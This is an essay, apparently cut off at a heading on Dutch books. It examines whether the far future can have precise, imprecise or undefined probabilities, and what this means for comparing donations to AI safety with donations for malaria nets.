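# Imprecise and Undefined Probabilities for the Far Future, and What They Mean for Prioritising AI Risk

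## The choice at issue and the terms needed to discuss it

Longtermism is, roughly, the view that improving the distant future is one of the main moral priorities of the present. Strong longtermism holds that the best choices today are mainly those with the best effects on the far future, which may begin as little as a hundred years from now. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley base the view on the premises that an astronomical number of people could live in the future and that a consequence matters just as much if it comes later. In practice, the view leads people to focus on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of another permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is one source of that risk. People often argue for spending money on AI safety by multiplying a very small reduction in the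 probability of catastrophe by a very large number of future lives.

Critics object to the probabilities in that product, and their objections have different implications for what a person should do. A worked example illustrates the differences.

### The donor's calculation

The example comes from *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, a 2019 working paper by the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill. A philanthropist named Shivani has $10,000 and wants to spend it in the way that would most improve the world. She could give it to the Against Malaria Foundation, which funds insecticide-treated bed nets. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that the foundation saves one life on average for every $3,500, so at that rate her gift would save about 2.9 lives.

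To value the alternative, she needs an estimate of how many people will live in the future. Greaves and MacAskill suppose a 1% chance that civilisation lasts for the billion years or so that the Earth stays habitable, with ten billion people living in each century. A billion years is ten million centuries, so that future would hold 10¹⁷ people, and 1% of 10¹⁷ is 10¹⁵, or one quadrillion. This figure is already an average over possible futures, and it counts no future people in the other 99% of cases.

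Their first long-run example is a grant programme to lower the chance of war between great powers and to study how global institutions should work. Suppose there is a 1% probability of a transition to a world government within a century. Suppose also that $1 billion of grants would raise the well-being of an average life under that government by 0.1%, with a 0.1% chance that the effect lasts until civilisation ends. Shivani's $10,000 is one hundred-thousandth of the billion, and Greaves and MacAskill assume that impact grows in proportion to spending. The sum is then:

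0.01 × 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.00001 × 10¹⁵ = 100 lives

The factors before the last multiply to 10⁻¹³, or one in ten trillion. One of those factors is the size of an improvement, so the product is not strictly a probability. But Greaves and MacAskill add up well-being across people, so improving a thousand lives by 0.1% each counts as much as one whole life. On that accounting, the gift is worth the same as a 10⁻¹³ increase in the probability that the entire future of 10¹⁵ people comes about. A gift to prevent extinction would have to lower the risk by the same 10⁻¹³ to be worth 100 lives.

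The AI example in the 2019 paper is simpler and gives a larger result. If $1 billion of well-targeted grants would cut the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 0.001 percentage points, then $10,000 would cut it by 10⁻¹⁰, which comes to 100,000 lives.

Two years later, the Global Priorities Institute (2021), which publishes the paper, announced a significantly revised version. In that version of *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) estimate that the nets save a life for about $4,000. They also split the AI figure into two parts. They put the chance of an AI-driven catastrophe over the coming century at no less than 0.1%, and estimate that $1 billion would reduce that chance by at least 1% in relative terms. Multiplying the two minimums again gives 0.001 percentage points. They replace the single estimate of 10¹⁵ with three estimates of the future's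 size, the smallest of which excludes both space settlement and conscious digital beings. The essay has since become a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism*, edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), but the table uses the 2019 and 2021 figures. The 2021 figures are per $100 in the original and are multiplied by a hundred here.

| Version | Use of the $10,000 | Change in probability | Expected future lives | Expected lives saved |
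|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Malaria nets | – | – | 2.9 |
| 2019 | Better world institutions | equivalent to 10⁻¹³ | 10¹⁵ | 100 |
| 2019 | AI safety | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10¹⁵ | 100,000 |
| 2021 | Malaria nets | – | – | 2.5 |
| 2021 | AI safety, main estimate | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10²⁴ | 100 trillion |
| 2021 | AI safety, low estimate | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10¹⁸ | 100 million |
| 2021 | AI safety, restricted estimate | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ | 10,000 |
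| 2021 | AI safety, pessimistic inputs | 10⁻¹⁵ | 10¹⁴ | 0.1 |

On the 2019 figures, the AI gift matches the nets if it lowers the risk by about 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁵. The estimate of 10⁻¹⁰ could therefore be 35,000 times too high and the gift would still match the nets, whereas the estimate for world institutions could be only 35 times too high. The nets win in the last row, which combines a 0.001% chance of catastrophe with a 0.001% chance that $1 billion would avert it. Greaves and MacAskill call this combination of beliefs unreasonable, but they grant that the point is contentious and that there is little objective guidance on such numbers. The dispute is about what justifies the inputs, not about the multiplication.

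### Probability, credence and expected value

Probabilities are defined using a sample space, events and a probability measure. The sample space is the set of all possible outcomes, such as the six faces for one roll of a die. An event is a set of outcomes, so "an even number" is the set of faces two, four and six. A probability measure assigns each event a number from 0 to 1, and assigns 1 to the whole sample space. If events cannot occur together, the probability that one of them occurs is the sum of their probabilities. For a fair die, each face has probability 1/6, so "an even number" has probability 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/2.

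How finely to divide the outcomes depends on the question. Max Daniel made this point on the Effective Altruism Forum, in reply to *A case against strong longtermism*, a post by Masrani, a graduate student in machine learning. A host who wonders how many guests will come to a Christmas party needs only the whole numbers as a sample space, and can ignore the positions of atoms in the room. Shivani might likewise start with two outcomes, an AI catastrophe this century and no such catastrophe.

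The probabilities in this debate are mostly credences, or degrees of belief, though the mathematics allows other interpretations. Someone who is exactly as confident of rain tomorrow as of drawing a red ball from an urn in which seven of the ten balls are red has a credence of 0.7 in rain. A precise credence is a single number like this one. Shivani's 10⁻¹⁰ is the difference between her precise credence in an AI catastrophe if she keeps the money and her precise credence in one if she gives it away. No experiment could detect a difference so small, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate it.

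Expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A ticket with a one-in-ten chance of paying $50, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of $5, although it never pays $5. The 100,000 lives are also an expected value. The gift to AI safety will almost certainly save nobody in the far future, and the figure comes from the small chance that the gift determines whether there is a far future at all. Shivani can prefer the AI gift because 100,000 exceeds 2.9 only if she also accepts the principle that one should choose the option with the highest expected value.

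### Four complaints about the numbers

Critics often make several objections at once. Masrani (2020), in *against longtermism*, attacked the donor's calculation. In *A response to the EA forum (part 2/4)*, he argued again that the set of possible futures is infinite, so the expected value of the future is undefined, and that even if it were defined, Shivani would be wrong to compare invented numbers with GiveWell's data. The first objection is about whether the expected value exists, and the second is about the evidence for it. Daniel had already noted that the first could mean either that no probability measure over the futures exists, or that many exist and nobody has a non-arbitrary way to pick one. He took a later comment by Masrani to confirm the second reading.

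#### No probability exists

Suppose someone asks how likely it is that a number drawn from all the positive whole numbers is even, if each number is equally likely to be drawn. No probability measure can make them all equally likely. The probabilities must add up to 1, but they add up to zero if each is zero, and to infinity if each is the same positive number, however small. The probability of an even number is therefore undefined, and further study cannot find it.

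Some critics place claims about the far future in this class. If they are right, the statement that $10,000 lowers existential risk by 10⁻¹⁰ has no content, so Shivani could not correct it by dividing by a thousand. The figure of 100,000 lives derived from it has no content either. She would have to choose on grounds that need no probabilities for distant events, such as the measured effect of nets on people now alive. Even then, she could not conclude that nets have the better total consequences, because saving lives today also changes who lives in later centuries.

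#### The probability exists but is hard to estimate

A bent coin has a definite chance of landing heads. Someone who has never tossed it doesn't know that chance, but could narrow it down with a few thousand tosses. We can't run repeated trials of AI catastrophe, and Greaves and MacAskill say that no hard quantitative evidence guides estimates of what AI safety work achieves.

The donor's method still works when she is unsure only about the size of the effect. If Shivani gives equal credence to a reduction of 10⁻¹⁰ and to one of 10⁻¹⁶, the average is about 5 × 10⁻¹¹, which is still worth 50,000 lives. The possibility that the effect is a million times smaller only halves her estimate. Doubt about the direction of the effect matters far more. If she thinks the gift is as likely to raise the risk by 10⁻¹⁰ as to lower it by that much, the average is zero and the nets are the better choice. Greaves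 and MacAskill reply that it would be overly pessimistic to think success no more likely than counterproductive results. They also point to options that suit an uncertain donor, such as paying for research into what works or saving the money until a better opportunity appears, though both make sense only if there is something to find out.

#### Rational belief is a range

Greaves and MacAskill borrow an example with two urns from the economist Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black, and the other holds red and black balls in unknown proportion. A person with precise credences might assign 0.5 to drawing red from either urn. But the evidence about the second urn hardly favours 0.5 over 0.4 or 0.6, so one may think a person's state of belief should cover all three values. Such a state is called an imprecise credence. Philosophers model it with a representor, a set of probability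 functions, none of which is singled out as correct. If the functions in the set give red probabilities ranging from 0.1 to 0.9, then red's lower probability is 0.1 and its upper probability is 0.9.

Suppose the probability functions in Shivani's representor put the reduction in risk from her gift anywhere from 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻¹⁰. With 10¹⁵ lives at stake, the gift is worth between 0.1 and 100,000 lives. The nets, at 2.9 lives, fall inside that range. She cannot average the two ends as she did before, because averaging requires weights, and choosing weights would amount to adopting a precise credence. On the usual reading, one option is better only if every function in the representor ranks it higher. Here some functions favour the gift and others favour the nets, so neither option is better.

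The two options are not equally good either. If they were, slightly cheaper nets that saved one more life would be the better option. They are not, because 3.9 lies between 0.1 and 100,000 just as 2.9 does. Options related in this way are incomparable, and philosophers have proposed several rules for choosing between them.

A range need not have this result. If the lowest reduction in Shivani's representor were 10⁻¹⁴, the AI gift would be worth at least ten lives on every function and would beat the nets outright. Greaves and MacAskill doubt that any reasonable representor includes a function as pessimistic as the last row of the table, though they say this is less clear than the corresponding claim about precise credences. That concession matters because a single such function is enough to break the unanimity in favour of the AI gift, as is a function on which AI safety work backfires.

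#### The probabilities exist but the expected value does not

The Pasadena game, to which Masrani appeals, has an undefined expected value even though every outcome has a well-defined probability. A gambler tosses a fair coin until it first lands heads. The chance that this happens on the first toss is 1/2, on the second 1/4, on the third 1/8, and so on. If heads first comes up on toss number n, the gambler wins 2ⁿ/n dollars when n is odd and loses that amount when n is even. Multiplying each payment by its probability gives the series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 and so on. Added in that order, the running total approaches about 0.69. If the gambler instead repeatedly counts one gain and then two losses, the total approaches about 0.35, and other orders can produce any total. Nothing in the game makes one order more correct than another, so none of these totals is the expected value.

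Shivani's problem could take the same form if there is no limit to how large the future might be and if some vast futures are wonderful and others terrible. She could then have a credence in each outcome and still have no total to compare with 2.9. Calling 10¹⁵ a conservative figure would not help, because larger populations always add to the expected number of people but can either raise or lower the expected sum of value. As one commenter on Masrani's post observed, the nets also have indirect effects on later generations, so a donor who counts those effects is comparing two undefined quantities.

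## Mathematical arguments about whether possible futures can have probabilities

The argument Masrani posted in December 2020 depends on how many possible futures there are, and takes no account of how good or bad any of them would be. He did not use the Pasadena game until 2021.

### The argument from infinitely many futures

At any moment, someone might shout a positive whole number. In one possible future someone shouts 1, in another someone shouts 2, and so on. Masrani labelled these futures f₁, f₂, f₃, …, with one future for each positive whole number. There are infinitely many such numbers, so the set of possible futures is infinite.

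Masrani next argued that counting, which works for the faces of a die, gives no proportions in an infinite set. His example was an infinite row of black and white balls, alternating in colour. Half of the first thousand are black, and so are half of the first million. Because the white balls never run out, the same balls can be rearranged so that two white ones follow each black one. About a third of any long stretch is then black. He also appealed to Hilbert's hotel, an imaginary hotel with infinitely many rooms, all occupied, which can still take a new guest if everyone moves up one room.

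The same would apply to the proportion of futures that contain more than a quadrillion people. Masrani argues that if that proportion depends on the order in which one lists the futures, it cannot serve as a probability, and the expected size of the future is undefined. Shivani would then have no defined number to compare with the 2.9 lives saved by nets.

Ben Chugg, who hosts a podcast with Masrani, stated the objection in terms of measure theory, the mathematics of length, volume and probability. He wrote that the set of futures lacks the structure that a well-defined probability measure needs, and would lack it even if the universe had a finite lifespan. He challenged his opponents to write out the sample space, the measure and the σ-algebra (the collection of events that receive probabilities).

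Some readers denied that the set is infinite. Someone who recited ten digits a second for a billion years would get through about 3 × 10¹⁷ digits, so if the universe ended then, nobody could finish reciting a longer number. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher with a background in pure mathematics, argued more generally that if the universe is finite in size and duration, and time passes in discrete steps, then matter can be arranged in only finitely many ways at each of finitely many moments.

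Masrani replied that one first lists the possibilities, then uses physics to give the physically impossible ones a probability of zero. A weather forecaster might list rain, snow, hail and a rain of frogs, and assign them probabilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0. But anyone who does this is already assigning probabilities across the whole list, which the argument was supposed to rule out. Still, nobody can be certain that the universe is finite, so it is worth assuming, as Masrani does, that the set of possibilities is infinite and asking what follows.

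### Infinite sets can have probabilities

Daniel distinguished the two readings of the objection in reply to Chugg's comment. The first reading, that no probability measure exists, fails for Masrani's example. If f₁ has a probability of 1/2, f₂ has 1/4, f₃ has 1/8, and so on, halving each time, the probabilities add up to 1. The probability that someone shouts an even number is then 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3. Reordering the futures doesn't change these sums, because positive numbers have the same total in any order. The shouted number also has an expected value, which is 1 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/4 + 3 × 1/8 + … = 2.

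The same method works for any countable set, meaning one whose members can be put in a list. Larger sets have probability measures too. As one commenter pointed out to Chugg, every non-empty set has a measure that puts all the probability on a single member. This measure is trivial, but mathematicians also have a useful one, called Wiener measure, for the continuous paths that a randomly jittering particle might follow. In the discussion of *Proving too much*, which Masrani posted in 2021, another commenter noted that an infinite number of futures does not by itself cause problems for expected values. The problems come from the values of the futures, and one infinitely good future and one infinitely bad one are enough to cause them.

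The example of the balls shows that counting cannot supply the measure. The philosopher Alexander Pruss shows in slides about infinitely many observers that proportions in larger and larger finite samples cannot supply it either, because they give each observer a probability of zero. The same problem arose earlier with equally likely whole numbers, and it matters only if we want to treat all the possibilities alike. Few people think, for example, that a passer-by is as likely to shout a particular number with a trillion digits as to shout 7.

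### Non-measurable sets

Under certain conditions, some sets cannot have a probability. A fair spinner is a pointer on a disc that is equally likely to stop anywhere on the rim. The probability that it stops in a given arc is the arc's share of the rim, so a quarter of the rim has probability 1/4.

We can sort the points on the rim into families, where two points belong to the same family if turning the disc by some fraction of a full turn, such as 3/7, carries one to the other. We form a set V by picking one point from each family, then make a copy of V rotated by each fraction of a turn. The copies never overlap, together they cover the rim, and we can list them because we can list the fractions. If the spinner is fair, every copy must have the same probability, but an infinite list of equal probabilities cannot add up to 1. No probability for V is consistent with the spinner being fair,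 so V is non-measurable.

The spinner still has a probability measure. Its σ-algebra leaves out V but contains the arcs and every set that one can build from them with countably many unions, intersections and complements. Daniel remarked that nobody can draw a set like V. V's existence depends on the axiom of choice, which allows infinitely many selections without a rule for making them. Mathematicians have constructed models with a weaker axiom in which every set of real numbers is measurable. Daniel thought it would be strange if the case for helping people a million years from now depended on which axioms one adopts.

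Unlike V, the events that matter to Shivani are measurable. For example, "an AI catastrophe before 2100" corresponds to an interval of dates, and intervals are measurable. The futures with shouted numbers raise no difficulty either, because they form a countable set, so the probabilities of the individual futures determine the probability of every event. When a commenter asked when anyone would have to deal with unmeasurable sets in practice, Masrani agreed that nobody would.

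Philosophers have nonetheless used such sets to argue about what form rational belief can take. Isaacs, Hájek and Hawthorne (2022), in *Non-measurability, imprecise credences, and imprecise chances*, argue that a non-measurable proposition can't have a precise probability but can have an imprecise one, and that an imprecise probability is much better than none. Dorr (2024), in *Does Non-Measurability Favour Imprecision?*, explains their reasoning with a lamp that lights only if a spinner stops at one of a set of "blessed" points. The set is non-measurable. Every measurable set inside it has probability 0, and every measurable set that contains it has probability 1. Those two numbers can be used as the lower and upper probabilities that the lamp lights. Someone who matches her credences to the chances then has an imprecise credence that the lamp will light, covering the whole range from 0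 to 1.

Dorr thinks this gives the wrong result when you learn from experience. Suppose a fair coin decides whether you receive the strange spinner or an ordinary one whose lamp lights on a third of the rim. You spin 30 times and the lamp lights 10 times, as you would expect from the ordinary spinner. According to Dorr, you should obviously become more confident that you have the ordinary one. But your exact sequence of results has a probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁹ with the ordinary spinner and anything from 0 to 1 with the strange one. If you update on each possibility in that range, your credence that you have the ordinary spinner goes from exactly 1/2 to a range from about 5 × 10⁻⁹ to 1.

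Thong (2023), in *Consequences of Assigning Non-Measurable Sets Imprecise Probabilities*, proves that when the proposal is applied to a bounded three-dimensional space, its defenders must also give up one of two plausible principles. The first is transitivity: if event B is no less probable than event A, and a third event C is no less probable than B, then C is also no less probable than A. The second is that adding to both A and B an event that overlaps neither leaves their ranking unchanged. Goodsell and Nebel, in *Symmetry, Invariance, and Imprecise Probability*, reject the symmetry argument on which the proposal rests.

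If Isaacs and colleagues are right, showing that a claim has no precise probability does not show that it has no probability at all. They also hold that non-measurability can affect apparently mundane propositions. If so, it can affect propositions about next week as well as the next billion years, and it gives Shivani no special reason to distrust her estimate for AI. Anyone who recommends that she use a range of probabilities has to appeal to the weakness of her evidence instead.

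### Party guests and the choice of a measure

Masrani said in the forum thread that his complaint was about choosing a measure, so his position is compatible with everything in the last two subsections.

Daniel replied that if an infinite set of futures made it impossible to choose a measure, short-term forecasts would have the same problem. His housemate might walk in and shout any whole number before his Christmas party the next day, so the set of possible futures up to the party is also infinite. By the same reasoning, he could have no probabilities for the number of guests, which he took to be absurd.

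People avoid the difficulty by grouping futures according to the property they care about. The event "twelve guests" contains every future in which twelve guests come, whatever anyone shouts. The host can give that event a probability of 0.3 without dividing the 0.3 among the futures in which his housemate shouts 1, 2 or 3. Daniel argued that longtermists can do the same, since the number of people alive in a trillion years is also a single whole number.

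A longtermist can answer Chugg's challenge in the same way, using the two-outcome sample space already suggested for Shivani. The four members of the σ-algebra are each outcome, the two together, and the empty event. The measure assigns probability p to an AI catastrophe this century and 1 − p to its absence. A commenter who sided with Masrani had objected that people can list the six outcomes of a die but not all the possible futures. Thornley replied that a longtermist doesn't need to list them all, because two outcomes are enough to set a lower bound on the value of reducing the risk.

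However, Shivani's whole calculation needs more than two outcomes. "No catastrophe" covers both futures with a few billion people and futures with 10¹⁷, and she needs an average over them to reach her figure of 10¹⁵. To calculate it, she must group futures by population and give each group a probability. The mathematics is no harder, but she must now justify many more probabilities, and grouping the futures does not determine what those probabilities are.

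For many ordinary events, knowledge from outside mathematics gives us a reason to choose one probability distribution over others. Daniel gave the example of a single radioactive atom that may decay at any time from now on. Dividing the next ten minutes by an infinite future would give a probability of zero. Physicists instead use an exponential distribution, in which the probability of decay within a time t is 1 − 2^(−t/h), where h is the half-life. If the half-life is ten minutes, the atom has a probability of 1/2 of decaying in that time. Many other distributions are mathematically possible, but physics gives a reason to use this one. Likewise, someone who has seen how a coin was made may have reason to give heads a probability of 0.6, although counting its two sides would suggest 0.5.

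### Probability as a tool

In his 2021 rejoinder, Masrani accepted probabilities for dice and party guests and tried to explain why the far future is different. He considered three readings of Greaves and MacAskill's premise that "in expectation, the future is vast in size." It could be a description of the future itself, a claim about what a rational person should believe, or an assumption that someone might find useful for some goal. Masrani preferred the third reading. On this view, people give each face of a die a probability of 1/6 because doing so works. If the die falls into sand instead of bouncing on a hard surface, they may choose other numbers or decide that probability is the wrong tool.

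This view rejects the idea that a rational person must have a credence in every claim, which Thornley had defended in the thread with an argument about bets. It lets longtermists assume a measure over possible futures, but they then have to show that their assumption is better than a rival one, and Masrani accepts only data and physical theory as support. A host estimating how many guests will come has data on how many people he invited and how often his friends cancel, and predictions about the atom rest on a well-tested theory. Masrani argues that forecasts of human society over a billion years have neither kind of support.

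He rules out a theory of the distant future based on the philosopher Karl Popper's argument about the growth of knowledge. In a commenter's reconstruction, two identical machines start in the same state, and one must predict what the other will have written an hour later. Because the machines pass through the same states at the same times, the first cannot finish its prediction before the second has finished writing. So no machine can predict what it will know before it knows it. On this argument, nobody can predict the course of history either, because discoveries shape it.

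That conclusion is too strong, because the reconstructed proof concerns complete, deterministic predictions, and Shivani needs only a probability for one broad feature of the future. The commenter added that if the proof ruled out her kind of estimate, it would seem to rule out short-term forecasts too. Masrani himself accepted long-term predictions in astronomy, on the grounds that the systems involved are cyclical and largely undisturbed from outside. Daniel compared AI risk with climate policy, which depends on future batteries, power sources and political decisions that nobody can predict in detail. Governments still plan for the climate, using conditional forecasts. He granted that there are more data on the climate than on AI, but considered this a difference of degree. Similarly, Cotton-Barratt noted that GiveWell's figures for bed nets include some subjective judgements.

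Masrani's demand for evidence does not depend on Popper's proof or on infinite sets. Suppose Shivani lowers the probability she gives to a future with 10¹⁷ people from 1% to one in a billion. The expected number of future people falls from 10¹⁵ to 10⁸, and the expected number of lives saved by her gift to AI safety falls from 100,000 to 0.01, far below the 2.9 from nets. Both sets of numbers are consistent with the rules of probability. If she prefers the 1%, she has to justify it from what she knows about the world, and the critics' remaining objection is that she knows too little. This objection would be just as serious if there were only a thousand possible futures.

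The Latecomer's *Don't make moral calculations based on the far future* makes this complaint without appealing to infinity. It argues that every action has too many possible consequences, good and bad, for anyone to justify an estimate of its value in a billion years. But it allows guesses about the next hundred years, and perhaps the next thousand. The choice of limit could change which gift Shivani prefers. With ten billion people living in each century, a reduction in risk of 10⁻¹⁰ is worth about one life if she counts a single century, which is less than the nets achieve. If she counts ten centuries, it is worth about ten lives, which is more than the nets achieve, provided that she can justify the 10⁻¹⁰.

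## Betting arguments and nested hypotheses about future population

In the thread under Masrani's post, Thornley gave another reply to the argument from infinitely many futures. He imagined having to bet either that the human population will be at least 8 billion next year or that it will be at least 7 billion. If the probabilities of both hypotheses are undefined, he wrote, it would seem permissible to bet on either. But clearly one ought to bet on "at least 7 billion", so he concluded that the probabilities are not undefined.

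### Next year's population

The premises show only that at least one of the two probabilities is defined. The doubtful premise is that undefined probabilities would make either bet permissible. Another commenter objected that logic alone makes the 7-billion bet better. Any population of at least 8 billion is also at least 7 billion, so the 7-billion bet wins whenever the 8-billion bet does. The table gives the payments for a $100 prize. Its last column adds a $1 fee, which was not part of Thornley's example.

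| Population next year | 8-billion bet | 7-billion bet | 7-billion bet with a $1 fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion or more | $100 | $100 | $99 |
| At least 7 but under 8 billion | $0 | $100 | $99 |
| Under 7 billion | $0 | $0 | −$1 |

Without the fee, the 7-billion bet never pays less than the 8-billion bet, and in the middle row it pays $100 more. Philosophers call this dominance. A person can see it in the table without giving any row a probability, so someone who thinks neither hypothesis has a probability still has a reason to choose the 7-billion bet. The commenter is right, and Thornley's argument fails as he stated it.

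The fee strengthens the argument. It makes the 8-billion bet better by $1 in the top and bottom rows, so neither bet dominates. Yet when Thornley was writing, at the end of 2020, the world had about 7.8 billion people, and almost anyone would have paid the dollar. Paying it increases expected value only if the middle row has a probability above 1%. So people make judgements about next year's population that cannot be derived from logic alone. Masrani can agree, because censuses and birth rates support those judgements, and he accepts probabilities that rest on data.

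The same test is much harder to apply to the far future. Suppose Shivani holds a free bet that there will be at least 10²⁴ future people, and someone offers to replace it with a bet on at least 10¹⁶ people for $1. She should pay only if she assigns more than 1% probability to a total between those two numbers, and the logic of the bets doesn't determine whether she should assign that much.

### What nesting establishes

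Let N be the number of people who will live from now on. If a is smaller than b, the hypothesis "N is at least a" covers every case in which N is at least b, together with the cases in which N lies between a and b. These two groups of cases do not overlap, so their probabilities add:

P(N ≥ a) = P(N ≥ b) + P(a ≤ N < b)

The last term cannot be negative, so P(N ≥ a) is at least as large as P(N ≥ b). Nesting establishes only this order among the hypotheses, and someone can respect it without assigning a precise probability to any of them.

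*Dutch Book Arguments and Imprecise Probabilities* (Bradley 2012) adapts an urn example from Ellsberg. The urn holds 100 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 70 are yellow or blue in some unknown proportion. Suppose we give probabilities only to the events whose chances we know, so "red" gets 0.3 and "yellow or blue" gets 0.7. Then "yellow" and "red or yellow" have no probability, but each still has an inner and an outer measure. The inner measure of an event is the largest probability of any event inside it that has one, and the outer measure is the smallest probability of any event that contains it and has one. These are 0 and 0.7 for "yellow", and 0.3 and 1 for "red or yellow". Although neither event has a defined probability, "red or yellow" is higher on both measures and is plainly the better bet, because it wins whenever "yellow" wins.

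This pattern holds whenever A entails B. Every event inside A is also inside B, so B's inner measure is at least as large as A's. Every event that contains B also contains A, so B's outer measure is at least as large too. Isaacs and colleagues use inner and outer measures as the lower and upper probabilities of non-measurable events, so neither probability can be higher for A than for B.

A representor can respect the ordering of these nested hypotheses while carrying no information about the far future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares a representor to a committee, with each probability function giving one member's opinions. Suppose the committee has one member for every possible way of spreading probability over the values of N. Some members are certain that N is enormous and others are certain that it is tiny, so the probability of reaching any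 threshold above zero ranges from 0 to 1. But every member gives "at least 10¹⁶" at least as much probability as "at least 10²⁴", so they all agree that a free bet on the first is no worse than a free bet on the second. The two ranges alone don't show this agreement, because they are identical.

Few people are that uncertain, but nesting also permits ranges that are less extreme and still very wide. The table gives an invented example. At ten billion people per century, 10¹¹ people corresponds to a thousand years of humanity and 10¹⁶ to a hundred million years. The last threshold is the 2021 main estimate of the future's size.

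| Number of future people | Lower probability | Upper probability |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10¹¹ | 0.1 | 0.99 |
| At least 10¹⁶ | 10⁻⁸ | 0.5 |
| At least 10²⁴ | 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.1 |

Both columns fall as the threshold rises, as nesting requires, but the probabilities in the last row differ by sixteen orders of magnitude. If Shivani's gift lowers the risk of losing a future of 10²⁴ people by 10⁻¹⁰, the possibility of that future is worth 0.001 lives at the lower probability and ten trillion at the upper. Counting the smaller futures at their minimum sizes raises the low figure to only about one life, which is still less than the nets save.

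Nesting does constrain the probability ranges. A lower bound on the probability of reaching a large population is also a lower bound for every smaller one, and an upper bound for a small population is also an upper bound for every larger one. Longtermists need a lower bound for the very large populations. Good evidence that humanity will last another thousand years would raise the lower probability in the first row, but would not by itself raise the one in the last row.

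### The two dice

Thornley's other example in the thread is harder to answer. He imagined a choice between betting that a six-sided die lands on 1 and betting that a twenty-sided die lands on 1. Clearly one ought to bet on the six-sided die. But neither result entails the other. The twenty-sided die can land on 1 when the six-sided die does not, so betting on the six-sided die does not dominate.

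A person who prefers the six-sided die must think it more likely that only the six-sided die shows 1 than that only the twenty-sided die does. For fair dice, the probabilities are 1/6 × 19/20 = 19/120 and 5/6 × 1/20 = 5/120. The preference depends on the judgement that each die's faces are equally likely, which the shape of the dice supports.

The dice example refutes anyone who thinks that logic is the only guide to betting, but it does not count against Masrani, who accepts probabilities for dice. Thornley's two outcomes for existential risk have nothing equivalent to a die's equally likely faces, because nobody has a list of equally likely futures with a known share that contain 10²⁴ people.

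### Comparisons without numbers

The economist John Maynard Keynes held that many pairs of probabilities cannot be compared. As the philosopher Broad (1922) summarised the view in a review, all probabilities lie between certain falsehood and certain truth, but innumerable series may lead from one to the other, and we can directly compare only probabilities in the same series. Where two series cross, their shared probability may allow an indirect comparison. Keynes gave the example of someone setting out for a walk when the barometer is high but the clouds are black. He thought that rain might then be neither more likely than not, nor less likely, nor exactly as likely, and that the walker could reasonably decide on a whim whether to take an umbrella.

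Ramsey (1922) offered two other explanations of such cases. He suggested that sometimes there is no probability because the evidence has no connection with the claim, as "Napoleon was a great general" has none with "my carpet is blue". In other cases, the probabilities may be numerical but our logical insight too poor to find the numbers. Keynes accepted that a person might fail to work out what the evidence supports. But he denied that more evidence would reveal the old probability, since a probability is relative to the evidence and new evidence produces a new one. If Ramsey's second explanation is right, Shivani should try to reason her way to a number, whereas if Keynes is right, there may be no number to find on the evidence she has.

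The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed how much one can derive from comparisons of likelihood alone. *Probing the Quantitative-Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* (2023) recounts a principle he proposed in 1937, which later writers call quasi-additivity. If an event C overlaps neither event A nor event B, then A is at least as likely as B exactly when "A or C" is at least as likely as "B or C".

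The ordering of nested hypotheses follows in two steps. First, the event that N lies between 10¹⁶ and 10²⁴ is at least as likely as an impossible event. Second, by quasi-additivity, adding "N is at least 10²⁴" to both sides preserves the ordering, so "N is at least 10¹⁶" is at least as likely as "N is at least 10²⁴". The derivation uses no numerical probabilities, which confirms that Thornley's population bet did not need them. However, Thong argues that defenders of imprecise probabilities for non-measurable events must choose between quasi-additivity and another principle, so they may keep the ordering of nested events and still lose other comparisons that seem just as natural.

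De Finetti also assumed that any two events can be compared in probability. The mathematician Koopman did not make this assumption in *The Bases of Probability*. His basic relation is "no more probable than", and his axioms allow pairs of events for which it holds in neither direction. He still obtained numerical probabilities for some events by comparing them with a standard.

### Bounds from an urn

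Koopman's standard is a set of mutually exclusive possibilities that a person regards as equally likely, such as draws from an urn of numbered balls. Suppose an urn holds a trillion balls, some of them marked, and Shivani can bet $100 either on drawing a marked ball or on there being at least 10²⁴ future people. If 300 billion balls are marked, she is confident that the draw is the better bet, so her upper probability for at least 10²⁴ future people is at most 0.3. If only one ball is marked, she is confident that the population bet is better, so her lower probability is at least 10⁻¹².

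Shivani might narrow the gap by considering other numbers of marked balls. Koopman defined two numbers for an urn with n balls. One is the largest number of marked balls for which drawing a marked ball is no more probable than the hypothesis, and the other is the smallest number for which it is no less probable. He divided each by n and proved that the results approach limits as n grows. These limits are the hypothesis's lower and upper probabilities. Koopman called a hypothesis "appraisable" if the two are equal, and their common value is its numerical probability. But if Shivani cannot say which bet is better with either a thousand or a billion balls marked, the finer comparisons possible with a larger urn will not help her make those comparisons.

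If she could compare every pair, she would switch from the population bet to the draw at some point as the number of marked balls rose one at a time. Her lower and upper probabilities would then differ by at most one ball's share of the urn. Suppes (1974), in *The Measurement of Belief*, proved that with n equally likely standard events, the bounds on any event's probability are at most 1/n apart. A hundred balls would fix her credence to within 0.01, a trillion would fix it to within 10⁻¹², and urns of unlimited size would fix a single number.

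So a precise credence requires assuming that the standard can be as fine as we like and that the person can compare every claim with it. Suppes called the first a structural assumption about a person's surroundings and denied that rationality requires it. He thought that imagining long sequences of coin tosses would not help a patient decide whether to have major surgery. He still assumed that any two claims can be compared.

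Shivani can easily find a standard fine enough to represent the 10⁻¹⁰ change in risk from her gift, since thirty-four tosses of a fair coin have about 17 billion equally likely sequences. She would find it much harder to compare that change with the chance of one particular sequence. An argument that she must have a precise credence is therefore weaker in assuming complete comparability than in assuming a fine standard.

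She can reject it and still reason systematically. *Preferential Structures for Comparative Probabilistic Reasoning* (2021) sets out a logic for sets of probability functions, in which one claim counts as at least as likely as another when its probability is at least as high under every function in the set. The logic drops the axiom that any two claims are comparable and replaces one other axiom. Judgements of the kind Koopman allowed can thus lead to a representor.

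### Dutch books

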